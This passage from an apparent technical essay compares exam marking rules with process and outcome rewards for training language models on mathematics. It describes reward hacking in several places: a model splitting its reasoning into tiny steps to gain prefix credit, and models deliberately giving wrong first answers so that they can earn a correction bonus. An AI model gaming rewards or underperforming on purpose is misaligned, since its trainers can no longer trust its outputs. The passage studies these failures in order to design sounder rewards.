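Follow-through separates the mistake from the correct work after it. Reinforcing the rearrangement and the solution of the quadratic does not directly make the mistake more likely, because a language model's training adjusts the probability of each line given the text before it. The model becomes more likely to write x² + 2x − 6 = 0 after x(x + 2) = 6, which is a correct step.

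This holds only if each line keeps its own credit. Under the summing rule in *DeepSeekMath*, Candidate A's follow-through scores of 1, 0, 1 and 1 become totals of 3, 2, 2 and 1 before any normalisation. The wrong line's total of 2 comes entirely from the correct algebra after it. The same line would get 3 in a fully correct solution, so getting 2³ right adds one point. If the lines after a mistake scored zero, getting 2³ right would add three points.

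An examiner intends a single slip to lose only one mark, so that a candidate who understands logarithms is not penalised heavily for it. In training, a larger penalty may be more useful, because the slip has made the answer wrong. Follow-through credit therefore seems safest when it applies only to the step that earned it and the outcome reward is a separate term.

### Arguments for stopping at the first error

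The main argument is that people can agree on where a solution first goes wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that a step's true score is rarely well defined, whereas the first error has a clear location. After that error, the right label depends on a convention. For example, candidates A and E both solve their own quadratics correctly, and only a note in the marking instructions establishes that A gets credit and E does not.

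Training also gives less reason than an exam does to credit correct work that follows a mistake. A candidate sits the exam once, so the marker has to look for evidence of skill wherever it appears. A model can attempt the question again, and the algebra it used after a mistake will often appear in successful solutions, where an ordinary outcome reward reinforces it.

A third concern is that a model could exploit mistakes that make the rest of a problem easier. If the reward credited every valid line after such a mistake, the model would earn credit for solving the easier version. An examiner can compare the difficulty of the remaining work with what the mark scheme expects, but an automatic judge that checks one line at a time has no such reference.

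However, stopping at the first mistake discards a lot of sound work. The judge that Xie and colleagues used passed 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers, compared with an average correct prefix of 34%. The difference suggests that perhaps a sixth of the steps in failed solutions are sound steps after a mistake, but this is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different models and judges.

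Some of those steps don't depend on the mistake. In the trigonometry question, the candidate who gave an impossible value for a sine goes on to find sin p = 4/5 from the other triangle. That value is correct and follows from the question alone, but a first-error label would leave it unjudged because it comes after the mistake.

### Checking each step against its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, separate steps that depend on a mistake from steps that merely come after it. They define the premises P_i of a step s_i as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader can check it:

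$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1, \qquad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in P_i$$

Here F is 1 if the listed steps are enough to check s_i and 0 otherwise. Drawing an arrow from each premise to the steps that use it turns the solution from a list into a graph.

A native error is a step that is itself faulty because of a miscalculation or a bad inference. An accumulation error is a valid step with at least one incorrect premise. Candidate A's second line is a native error, and the last two lines are accumulation errors. The independent value of sin p would count as correct.

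To find these labels, Mukherjee and colleagues first have a language model list the premises of each step. The model then checks the step by itself for mathematical errors, and against its premises for logical inconsistencies. The researchers hide the rest of the solution during these checks because irrelevant context is known to make language models worse at word problems. Finally, a search through the graph marks the valid steps that depend on incorrect ones.

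They tested this on solutions that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote for grade-school and competition problems. Checking each step against its premises identified errors more accurately, by 6 to 16 percentage points, than having a model read the whole solution so far and label the step directly. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, found premises fairly reliably. On the competition problems it found 97% of them, compared with 82% for the 8B version, although 30% of the steps it listed were unnecessary. Extra premises add clutter but do less harm than missing ones, which can make a valid step impossible to check. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a diagnostic tool that uses the same idea, with GPT-5 choosing the premises.

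Labels that separate native errors from accumulation errors give a reward designer a choice that first-error labels don't. The reward could penalise native errors and either leave accumulation errors out of the update or give them some credit, as an examiner would. The labels don't determine which is better. They also contain no rule about difficulty or method, so Candidates A and E would get the same labels after the mistake.

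Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) take an intermediate position in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, a benchmark for models that reason about sound recordings. They labelled 23,497 steps in 3,872 solutions from six models. They count a later step as correct if it is locally valid and merely restates or organises the reasoning so far, and as wrong if it treats an earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the argument, rule out an option or reach the final answer. If a model reports a dog bark that isn't in the recording and later uses the bark to choose an answer, both steps count as wrong and get the label for hearing something that wasn't there.

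Under this rule, Candidate A's third line might pass as a restatement of the second, but the last line would fail because it turns the error into an answer. A school examiner gives that last line a mark. Zhao and colleagues were lenient in a different way. They told the two models that produced the initial labels to count a false remark as correct if nothing later relies on it and it doesn't appear in the answer. An examiner would often ignore such a remark too.

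The rule suits the benchmark, which tests whether a verifier can detect reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion, but it would measure algebraic skill poorly. Labelling the later steps with the original type of error is useful for either purpose, because it shows that several wrong steps have a single cause.

### Crediting the work before the mistake

Liu and colleagues call their method of rewarding correct prefixes Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO). VPPO treats the first step that the PRM scores below 0.8 in a failed rollout as the error. On 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, this rule found the exact first error 63.2% of the time, placed it too early 25.0% of the time and too late 7.3% of the time, and found no error in 4.5% of cases.

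The researchers consider only late stops harmful, because they reward a wrong step. Early stops still reward correct work, though less of it, and a failed solution in which the PRM finds no error gets no partial credit. By this measure, the signal was safe in 92.7% of cases. The researchers also used these solutions to choose the threshold, so the figure may be slightly too high.

Before comparing rollouts, VPPO gives the token at position t of rollout i the credit

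$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is correct} \\ \alpha & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is incorrect and token } t \text{ is in the rewarded prefix} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with α = 0.5 in the main experiments. It then averages the credit over each rollout's tokens and subtracts the mean of these averages across the group. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which can be tiny when the averages are close together and would inflate the credit. For one model that had already learned to follow instructions, the researchers also raised any negative credit in the prefix to zero.

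The table applies this to Candidate A's solution, assuming the four lines are equally long and the whole first line earns the reward. The last column shows a hypothetical variant that gives α to every line that earned an exam mark.

| Line | VPPO, other three attempts correct | VPPO, all four make the slip | Follow-through variant, all four make the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₂(x(x + 2)) = 3 | −0.281 | +0.375 | +0.125 |
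| x(x + 2) = 6 | −0.781 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| x² + 2x − 6 = 0 | −0.781 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| x = −1 + √7 | −0.781 | −0.125 | +0.125 |

When every attempt fails, VPPO still reinforces the correct first line, whereas the model would learn nothing from an outcome reward. When the other attempts succeed, even the correct line gets negative credit unless the researchers' adjustment raises it to zero. VPPO also penalises the last two lines as much as the mistake, although a first-error label doesn't show whether those lines are correct. The follow-through variant would put the whole penalty on the line with the mistake.

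Liu and colleagues argue that correct prefixes are worth keeping because they can often be continued to a correct answer. On the 30 questions of AIME 2025, they sampled 32 solutions per question, cut the failed ones at the first error and sampled 32 continuations from each prefix. Eight questions with no correct original solution had at least one successful continuation, while one question had a correct original solution but no successful continuation. The comparison is uneven because a question with 32 failed solutions could get up to 1,024 continuations, so some of the eight successes may be due to the extra attempts.

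They also prove a result for a simplified problem with H steps, two options at each step and a single correct path. With only an outcome reward, the number of samples a learner needs grows roughly as 2^H/H, because it learns nothing until it guesses the entire path. With credit for the correct prefix, the number grows roughly in proportion to H, because the learner can master one step at a time. The proof assumes that the PRM always finds the first error and that a wrong turn can never lead back to the answer.

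In practice the gains were modest. The table gives average accuracy on eight sets of competition and other mathematics problems.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 16.8% | 37.1% |
| GRPO | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 34.0% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| Outcome reward mixed with the average PRM score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
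| Whole-solution reward based on the share of steps before the first error | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
| VPPO | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

VPPO scored 1.0 to 1.5 points higher than the version of GRPO that also leaves out the standard deviation, which is the fairest comparison. VPPO had the best average for all three models but not the best score on every test. For the 8B model, two thirds of VPPO's advantage over ordinary GRPO comes from one competition, HMMT February 2025, where VPPO's accuracy was 12.9% and GRPO's was 5.4%.

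The fifth row provides little evidence on whether credit should stay on the correct steps or spread over the whole solution. With the settings that Liu and colleagues obtained from that method's designers, a failed solution can earn at most about 0.00005, so the partial credit is negligible whenever any attempt in the group succeeds.

VPPO also made the models more likely than GRPO did to solve a question at least once in many attempts. On the two AIME sets, the 8B model solved 59.9% of questions within 128 attempts after VPPO, compared with 53.3% after GRPO. For the other two models, the gains over GRPO were 3.5 and 2.5 points. This fits the argument that rewarding prefixes helps a model keep trying approaches it has not yet completed, whereas an outcome reward favours those that have already worked.

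Two details of the experiments resemble problems in mark schemes. Liu and colleagues first rewarded the entire correct prefix, and the model learned to split its reasoning into tiny numbered steps. One algebra solution ran to 26 steps, compared with four under the final version. Smaller steps let the model move more text in front of the first error. They then withheld the reward from the end of the prefix, over a stretch as long as the question. Average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base was 34.4% without this change, barely above GRPO, and 35.4% with it. On a solution as short as Candidate A's, the change would probably remove all the partial credit.

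Average accuracy was about the same with α at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but at 0.9 it fell to 33.0%, below GRPO's. This agrees with the olympiad view that an unfinished solution should be worth clearly less than a finished one.

Liu and colleagues didn't test adding credit for sound work after the first error. Their results support giving some credit for the correct steps before it, but don't show whether follow-through credit would help further.

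### Can a model grader follow through correctly?

Follow-through is useful as a reward only if the grader can tell which later marks a mistake rules out. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement on 224 handwritten high-school exam responses, 16 for each of 14 problems on trigonometric functions, sequences, derivatives and conic sections. The researchers transcribed and translated the responses, and experts marked them step by step. Four models then graded the responses using the problem, the reference solution and a mark scheme.

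For comparison, the researchers had a range of mostly small models write 224 student-style solutions to the same problems, which experts marked in the same way. The table shows how often each grader gave exactly the expert's mark and how often it was off by at least two marks.

| Grader | Students: same mark | Students: two or more marks away | Synthetic: same mark | Synthetic: two or more marks away |
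|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

A second person re-marked 50 of the student responses, giving the same mark in 82.0% of cases and never differing by two marks or more. The mean squared difference between the two people's marks was 0.18, so the scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently. Gemini's marks differed more from the expert marks, with a mean squared difference of 2.96 on student work and 1.24 on synthetic work.

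Mao and colleagues suggest that students' mistakes are harder to grade because they are less predictable. The highest probability that a small language model gave to any token of the next step averaged 0.11 for students' faulty work and 0.33 for synthetic faulty work. Rewriting 72 badly graded student responses in a standard format still left 88.9% of the marks off by at least two, so untidy presentation is unlikely to be the main cause.

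The synthetic columns are more relevant to step-level reward, where the grader marks a model's own rollouts. Their results are also more encouraging, but Gemini still misjudged about one synthetic solution in eight by two marks or more, and a training run would repeat such errors thousands of times.

The researchers examined the 64 student responses on which Gemini's marks differed most from the experts'. In 26 of them, the disagreement was about how serious a mistake was, and often the model had given follow-through credit that the experts considered unwarranted. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, and 18 involved missing steps or unusual presentation.

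In their most extreme example, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The later parts asked for properties of the function and a proof of an inequality. The expert gave 2 marks out of 14 and Gemini gave 11. Gemini's response identified the mistake and pointed out that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one, −1/2, on the interval in question, but it still credited most of the later work.

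Under the Scottish rules, the mark would probably fall between the two. The marker must read the later work, and finding the period of a wrong function can be as hard as finding the period of the right one. But the marker would normally withhold the last mark for the proof, because a coincidence let the student reach the required result from a false starting point. The expert's mark of 2 reflects a stricter convention, so Gemini's error comes partly from applying a different policy from the experts'. Mao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from cases where the model identified the student's mistake but still gave too many marks.

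Changing the instructions did not fix this. A prompt called "Follow-Through First" asked Gemini to continue unclear or incomplete reasoning in the student's own direction before scoring it. The share of marks that were off by two or more rose from 28.7% to 33.9%. Despite its name, the prompt is a poor test of the exam rule, because examiners give credit for what a candidate has written and do not complete the work for them. A prompt with an extra verification stage also increased these errors, to 34.8%. Exact agreement remained below 40% for both Gemini and Qwen when they were shown two marked responses to the same problem.

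Reasonable markers can differ widely over a single slip. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) had models grade handwritten university-level solutions, some with deliberate mistakes. In one solution, the student used 0.16 m for the distance between two plates instead of the 0.15 m given in the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor numerical error, carried it forward and gave 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1, on the grounds that the wrong distance invalidated the field strength and the acceleration calculated from it.

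Under the Scottish rule for copying errors, the student would lose only the next available mark, which agrees with the model's 4 out of 5. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that other human markers might have used different criteria. They found that several models had almost no grading error on perfect scripts but much more on imperfect ones, with a slight tendency to overmark. Models that solved text-based physics problems better also tended to grade imperfect scripts more accurately, although the researchers compared only a few.

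A mark scheme can reduce disagreement by listing in advance the results that follow from likely mistakes. For the trigonometry question, the Scottish instructions list the values of sin(p + q), cos(p + q) and tan(p + q) that follow from each of two wrong uses of Pythagoras' theorem. In training, algebra software could substitute any wrong value into the remaining steps and check whether the model's later results match. The grader would then only have to decide whether the mistake had changed the method or made the problem easier.

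## Corrections, crossed-out work and several attempts

Some candidates notice a mistake, cross out the working and start again, while others leave two or three attempts on the page without choosing between them. Reasoning models also revise their work, but they can't cross anything out, so a discarded attempt stays in the solution with the one that replaced it.

### What examiners do with discarded work

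Qualifications Scotland tells markers to mark legible crossed-out working unless the candidate has replaced it, in which case they mark only the replacement. Pearson has the same rule. A candidate who crosses out a half-finished solution and writes nothing in its place therefore keeps any marks it earned. Candidates who correct a mistake lose no marks for it, but those who replace good work with worse work are marked only on the worse version.

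The boards differ over attempts that the candidate has left standing. If a Scottish candidate doesn't identify a final answer, the marker marks every attempt. Among attempts that use the same strategy, the lowest mark counts. If the candidate tried different valid strategies, the marker does this for each one and awards the highest result. With m_{s,a} for the mark of attempt a at strategy s, the candidate gets

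$$\max_s \, \min_a \, m_{s,a}$$

In the board's example, two attempts at one strategy are worth 3 and 4 marks, and two attempts at another are worth 1 and 5. Each strategy gets the lower of its two marks, 3 and 1, and the candidate gets the higher of those results, 3, although the page contains a five-mark solution. Crossing out the one-mark attempt would have raised the result to 5.

Pearson's examiners mark the response the candidate has indicated or, if there is none, the most complete answer. In the Scottish example, this rule could give anything from 1 to 5 marks, depending on how far the candidate got in each attempt.

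Suppose a candidate can't decide whether 2³ is 6 or 8 and writes out the logarithm question both ways, with one version worth 3 marks and the other 4. Under the Scottish rule the candidate gets 3, half a mark less than they would average by crossing one out at random. Under Pearson's rule only one version counts, so leaving both gains nothing. In Scotland, though, trying a second strategy can raise the mark and never lower it. That seems fair, because a second method shows further mathematics, whereas a candidate who writes two versions of one calculation is only leaving the marker to pick the right one.

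The Scottish rule can be severe. In one question on the 2026 Higher paper, candidates have to find f(g(x)), where f(x) = 2x² + 5 and g(x) = x + 3. A candidate writes 2x² + 5 and then, on the next line, the correct 2(x + 3)² + 5. Under the marking instructions, this counts as two attempts and earns neither of the two marks. The candidate would probably have earned both marks if the lines had been in the opposite order, because both boards normally ignore wrong working after a correct answer.

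### How rewards treat an abandoned attempt

An outcome reward depends on one final answer, so the model is graded on whichever attempt it submits as final. A checker that accepted the right answer anywhere in the text would encourage the model to list candidates. An examiner ignores replaced work, but GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so training reinforces the abandoned mistake along with the correction. To avoid this, a trainer would have to leave the tokens of the abandoned attempt out of the update.

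Step-level rewards require someone to label the lines a model abandons. Suppose a model solving x + 8 < 3(x − 2) + 20 makes the common mistake of expanding 3(x − 2) as 3x − 2, and reaches x > −5. It tests x = −4 in the original inequality, gets 4 < 2, which is false, and starts again. The exam column below assumes that a candidate did the same and crossed out the first attempt.

| Line | Exam mark | First-error label | Label for the solution so far | Labels that allow correction |
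|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 8 < 3x − 2 + 20 | not marked | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| −2x < 10 | not marked | none | wrong | wrong |
| x > −5 | not marked | none | wrong | wrong |
| Test x = −4: 4 < 2 is false | none available | none | wrong | correct |
| x + 8 < 3x − 6 + 20 | 1 | none | wrong | correct |
| −2x < 6 | 1 | none | wrong | correct |
| x > −3 | 1 | none | wrong | correct |

The fourth column follows Jia and colleagues. Once a solution contains an error, every longer version of it does too, so no correction can restore its score. Taking the minimum of the step scores has a similar effect, because an abandoned mistake still sets the score even when the later steps have good labels, as it would for a Scottish candidate who did not cross it out.

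### A PRM for solutions with corrections

The last column follows *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first tested how well existing PRMs judge solutions with corrected mistakes, using two sets of solutions that all reached the right answer. In one set every step was right, and in the other the model had made a mistake and then corrected it. All three PRMs were worse at recognising the self-corrected solutions as correct. Accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from 0.93 to 0.59 for Skywork-PRM, and from 0.79 to 0.27 for the Math-Shepherd PRM.

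These solutions do contain wrong steps, so a low score is partly justified. But using the scores as a reward would penalise the model for finding its own mistakes.

Yang and colleagues therefore wrote two rules for labelling the steps after an error. Under Error Propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on the error without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under Error Cessation, a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. The first rule is stricter than exam marking, under which −2x < 10 would earn follow-through credit if the candidate had left it in place.

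A reasoning model applied the rules to produce the labels. When people checked such labels, they accepted 96.3% of those by OpenAI's o1 but only 66.8% of those by GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) on 1.7 million samples. They tested it by having it choose the best of 64 solutions, guide a search by choosing the best of eight candidates for each step, and judge individual steps. The score for judging steps is F1, which combines the share of accepted steps that are right with the share of right steps that the PRM accepts.

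| PRM | Best of 64, MATH500 | Search, MATH500 | F1 on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 77.6% | 73.8% | 0.768 |
| Math-Shepherd | 77.8% | 70.2% | 0.523 |
| Skywork-PRM | 75.4% | 74.0% | 0.512 |
| Yang and colleagues | 81.6% | 75.0% | 0.828 |

The Math-Shepherd and Skywork PRMs accepted only 38% and 35% of the correct steps. Qwen's accepted 97% but also let through many wrong ones. The new PRM accepted 81%, and 85% of the steps it accepted were correct. This comparison favours the new PRM, because the test labels follow its own two rules and came partly from o1. The selection and search results are fairer because they depend only on final answers, but the lead in search is small. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the new PRM tied with Math-Shepherd's at 8 correct answers in selection and led by 5 to 4 in search. Its lead was larger on a harder test, in which another model had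 written ten solutions per AIME question and at most two were correct. The new PRM picked a correct solution for 16 questions, compared with 11 for the next best PRM.

It is less clear that the labels after the first error are responsible for the result. Yang and colleagues retrained the PRM with each solution cut off at its first error, and best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500 fell from 79.2% to 78.0%. When they added enough truncated solutions to restore the original number of labels, accuracy returned to 79.2%. On AIME, training with the full labels led to 7 correct answers, compared with 5 for truncated solutions. The later steps seem useful mainly because they provide more labels per solution. The researchers used the PRM only to choose solutions and steps, not to train a solver.

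### Noise in Monte Carlo labels

Self-correction causes particular trouble for Monte Carlo labels, because a model that continues from a faulty step may repair it later, and the step then counts as correct. The labels also depend on which model is used. When Yang and colleagues had two models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, label the same 1,000 solutions, the models agreed on only 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as the solutions grew longer.

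Producing these labels also takes a lot of computing. Generating eight continuations for each of about a million steps took roughly 23,000 hours on A100 chips. The resulting PRM selected correct answers for 76.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 78.6% for a PRM trained on the same solutions with the two rules.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, kept the Monte Carlo method but removed the misleading successes. They used a language model to check whether each continuation that reached the right answer had explicitly revised the step in question. If it had, they counted the continuation as a failure for that step. The step then gets no credit for being corrected later, which is close to the exam rule for replaced work.

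Measured against human labels from PRM800K, the filtering raised the labels' F1 by between 3.3 and 16.4 points, depending on the model that wrote the continuations. The largest gain was from 0.521 to 0.685. The PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 to 44.3, and then to 57.4 when the researchers also used the PRM to revise labels that differed strongly from its predictions. In one example, a solution treats 481 as prime, though it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on filtered labels gave it 42.6.

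The practical gain was smaller. When the PRMs chose among eight solutions, average accuracy rose from 71.5% with the ordinary labels to 75.9% with both changes, but a simple majority vote got 75.8%.

### Paying for corrections

Unlike exams, some training rewards give a bonus for correcting a mistake, because an outcome reward alone may teach little self-correction. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, trained a model that reads images and text to write a first solution and then a second. When the reward was 1 for a right second answer and 0 otherwise, the first and second solutions remained nearly equal in accuracy throughout training.

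They then tried a reward that gave 1.0 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.75 for being right both times. After about 200 training steps, the model began to give a wrong first answer despite reasoning correctly, and then make a trivial correction. Training became unstable, and the model's reasoning got worse overall.

Comparison within a group makes the incentive stronger than it looks from the rewards alone. Suppose three rollouts are right both times and a fourth is wrong first and right second. The rewards are 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.0. Under GRPO's formula, the fourth gets a credit of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so training discourages three straightforward, correct solutions.

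Ding and colleagues took their reward from *SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025), but SRPO's totals rank the two cases in the opposite order. The table leaves out SRPO's rewards for format and length. Its last column shows SCoRe, an earlier method from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). SCoRe adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the reward for the second attempt, where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The totals add the rewards for both attempts, with α = 10.

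| First answer, then second | Ding and colleagues | SRPO | SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1.0 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Right, then right | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | −0.25 | 0.25 | −9 |

The first two columns differ only by half a point, which SRPO awards for a correct first answer and the version that failed in effect awards for a correct second answer.

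SCoRe's totals look much riskier, but the method also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, most strongly on the first attempt in the early stage of training. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) reran SCoRe on two models and found no collapse. For one, Gemma-2 9B, first answers were right 32.9% of the time after SCoRe, compared with 27.0% before training and about 37% after the other methods tested. The smaller gain is what one would expect if the bonus kept first-answer accuracy down, though results varied a good deal between runs.

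*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends giving bonuses only when the final answer is right. That wouldn't have helped here, because Ding and colleagues already rewarded a correction only when the second answer was right.

Treating the first solution as an examiner treats replaced work did help. In the first stage of their method, Ding and colleagues leave the first solution out of the update and train only on the second, with the same reward as before, so the model gains nothing by learning to make mistakes in the first. They also create more examples of correction by combining each of eight first solutions with each of eight second ones from the same group, which gives 64 pairs to choose from. In a later stage they train on the first solution too, but only where the two goals don't conflict. Average accuracy over seven tests was 1.0 point higher than with the best ordinary outcome-reward method.

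Other methods similarly separate the mistake from the repair. *ScRPO* (2025) stores wrong solutions, prompts the model to reflect on them, and credits only the text of the correction. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) starts from a solution that has just gone wrong and trains the model to prefer a corrected step to one that continues the error. *REIN* (2026) rewards the model for correctly judging its draft answer, whether or not it then changes the answer. Endorsing a right draft earns the same reward as rejecting a wrong one, so the model has no incentive to write a wrong draft.

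A corrected error therefore needn't cost anything, but it shouldn't earn more than getting the answer right the first time.

### Choosing the final answer

Exam boards expect candidates to choose between their own attempts, and models can be poor at this. Abbasloo and Cheng put 327 questions to two small models and challenged each answer with arguments from 17 sources, including the model itself. When the model was right and the challenge wrong, Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. When the challenge was right and the model wrong, Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 84.1% of the time and Gemma-2 9B 93.2%. Both results mostly reflect the models' tendency to give way when challenged, whatever the argument.

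The researchers trained each model to answer a question, challenge its own answer in a separate context, judge that challenge, and then answer again. The reward is 1 for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct judgment of the challenge. The model loses 0.5 for abandoning a correct answer and 0.5 for rejecting a valid challenge. The credit for the final answer doubles if both the first answer and the challenge were wrong.

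A right answer that the model keeps can therefore earn 2.4. A wrong first answer that the model corrects can earn 1.4 if the challenge supplied the right answer, and 2.4 if the model had to find it unaided, so starting with a wrong answer never earns more. Abbasloo and Cheng had seen a model give worse first answers so that it had something to correct, and they checked whether this happened here. On nine public benchmarks, Qwen's first answers improved slightly, from 53.3% to 55.6% correct.

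After training, the models kept a correct answer against a wrong challenge 88.9% and 89.5% of the time. They also became less likely to accept a correct challenge, doing so only 53.3% and 55.4% of the time. Average accuracy after a challenge still rose from 50.0% to 55.9% for Qwen and from 19.9% to 37.8% for Gemma, compared with 50.1% and 23.1% when training rewarded only the first answer.

Training the model only to reconsider its answer didn't teach it to choose between answers. When Qwen was rewarded for its revised answer but given no argument to judge, it abandoned a correct answer on 15.0% of all questions, compared with 10.3% before training and 1.0% with the full method.

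### Checks that find nothing

Most of a reasoning model's checks correct nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps in four models' solutions to competition and other mathematics problems. Often a third or more of the steps were reflections on the model's own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of these reflections rechecked earlier results, and about 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model already had. Reflection was most frequent on MATH500, even though it is easier than the AIME problems in the same study.

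Long and colleagues then interrupted rechecks similar to past ones that had found nothing, which cut the number of tokens by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. A confirming check has some value, since nobody knows the result beforehand, but rewarding every check would mostly reward repetition. Xie and colleagues found in their experiments with step-wise rubrics that models loop even without such a reward.

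Two methods try to reward only useful reflection. *OPERA* (2026) rewards a reflection only if it makes the reference response more likely, and gives less reward for each further one. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) have a judge score reflections from 0 to 10. The judge looks for a truthful verdict on the earlier step, a specific diagnosis and a workable correction, and marks down empty repetition. For a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to critique its own solutions, this training raised average accuracy on four tests from 61.7% to 65.1%.

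Wang, Song and colleagues also report that the share of effective reflections rose from 0.43 to 0.54. But they count every reflection in a solution with a right answer as effective, even a third check that 6 × 2 = 12, so the share can rise simply because the model gets more answers right.

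## Long but valid work

A third check that 6 × 2 = 12 adds nothing to a solution, but it contains no error for a marker to penalise. The table shows four of the things verbosity can mean, as they might appear in a solution of x + 8 < 3(x − 2) + 20.

| Kind | Example | What a marker usually does |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps written out | Writing x + 8 < 3x + 14 and x < 3x + 6 on the way to −2x < 6 | Gives full marks |
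| True but unused statement | Noting that x = 0 satisfies the inequality | Ignores it |
| Repetition | Writing −2x < 6 twice | Ignores the second copy |
| Work after the answer | Adding that the smallest integer solution is −2 | Ignores it, unless the scheme says otherwise |

In *How Are Proofs Graded?*, Criley gives full credit to any complete and correct proof, however many steps it has. If a proof is incorrect or incomplete, Criley strikes out the unnecessary and incorrect steps, finishes the proof in as few steps as possible, and bases the credit on the student's share of the finished proof. Suppose a student writes ten lines, four of them true but unnecessary, and the proof needs two more. The student contributed six of the eight necessary lines, or 75%. If the unnecessary lines counted, the share would be ten out of twelve, or 83%.

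A step-level reward could use this rule if the grader could identify which steps the conclusion depends on. The premise links that Mukherjee and colleagues extract would show this, because no chain of premises connects an unused step to the answer.

Qualifications Scotland tells markers not to penalise working after a correct answer unless the instructions for the question require it. In a question about points on a line, one candidate correctly shows that the vector DE is twice EF, then writes the false statement 2DE = EF, and still gets all three marks. The differentiation question on the same paper has an exception. A candidate who finds the gradient, 8/3, and then finds the perpendicular gradient loses the last mark, presumably because the extra work suggests that they misread the question. An outcome reward is stricter than the general rule, since a model that reaches the right answer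 but then keeps working and submits a wrong one gets nothing.

Some teachers also mark clarity. The *Math 99 Partial Credit Policy* (1999), written for a course on proof techniques, gives students less partial credit if the teacher has to guess whether they understood what they wrote. It also discourages them from writing things they know to be wrong in the hope of a few marks. They can earn some credit by admitting that they can't do the problem and explaining what they don't understand. Marking clarity doesn't penalise length as such, because a clear explanation may be longer than an obscure one. Olympiad markers don't reward length as such, so Bob's five pages of coordinates would earn nothing.

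### How the number of steps changes a score

Step-level rewards are often less neutral. Suppose a PRM gives 0.98 to every step of a valid proof.

| Aggregation rule | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.90 | 19.60 |
| Product | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.98 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a model can quadruple it by splitting a five-step proof into twenty smaller steps. The same split loses the model a quarter of its reward if the scores are multiplied. A five-step proof with one doubtful step scored at 0.72 would have a product of 0.66, almost the same as the valid twenty-step proof.

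The lower product is reasonable if the twenty steps contain four times as much reasoning, because there are more places to go wrong, but not if someone has just cut each of five steps into four. In that case, a well-calibrated PRM would give each smaller step about 0.995, and the product would return to 0.90. So the product is fair to detailed working only if the PRM adjusts its scores to the size of the steps.

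The minimum stays at 0.98 only because every step has the same score. Real scores vary, and a longer proof is more likely to include a low one. If the scores of valid steps are normally distributed around 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected minimum is 0.84 for five steps and 0.81 for twenty.

Outright false alarms do more damage. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps at random, it will reject at least one step in 10% of valid five-step proofs and 33% of valid twenty-step proofs. Real graders can be much worse. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) had GPT-5-mini judge steps from PRM800K, and their figures imply that it rejected about 16% of the valid ones. At that rate, 43% of valid five-step solutions would have no step rejected, but only 3% of valid twenty-step solutions would. This assumes the errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster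 in certain solutions, which would make the effect smaller.

### PRMs that favour longer steps

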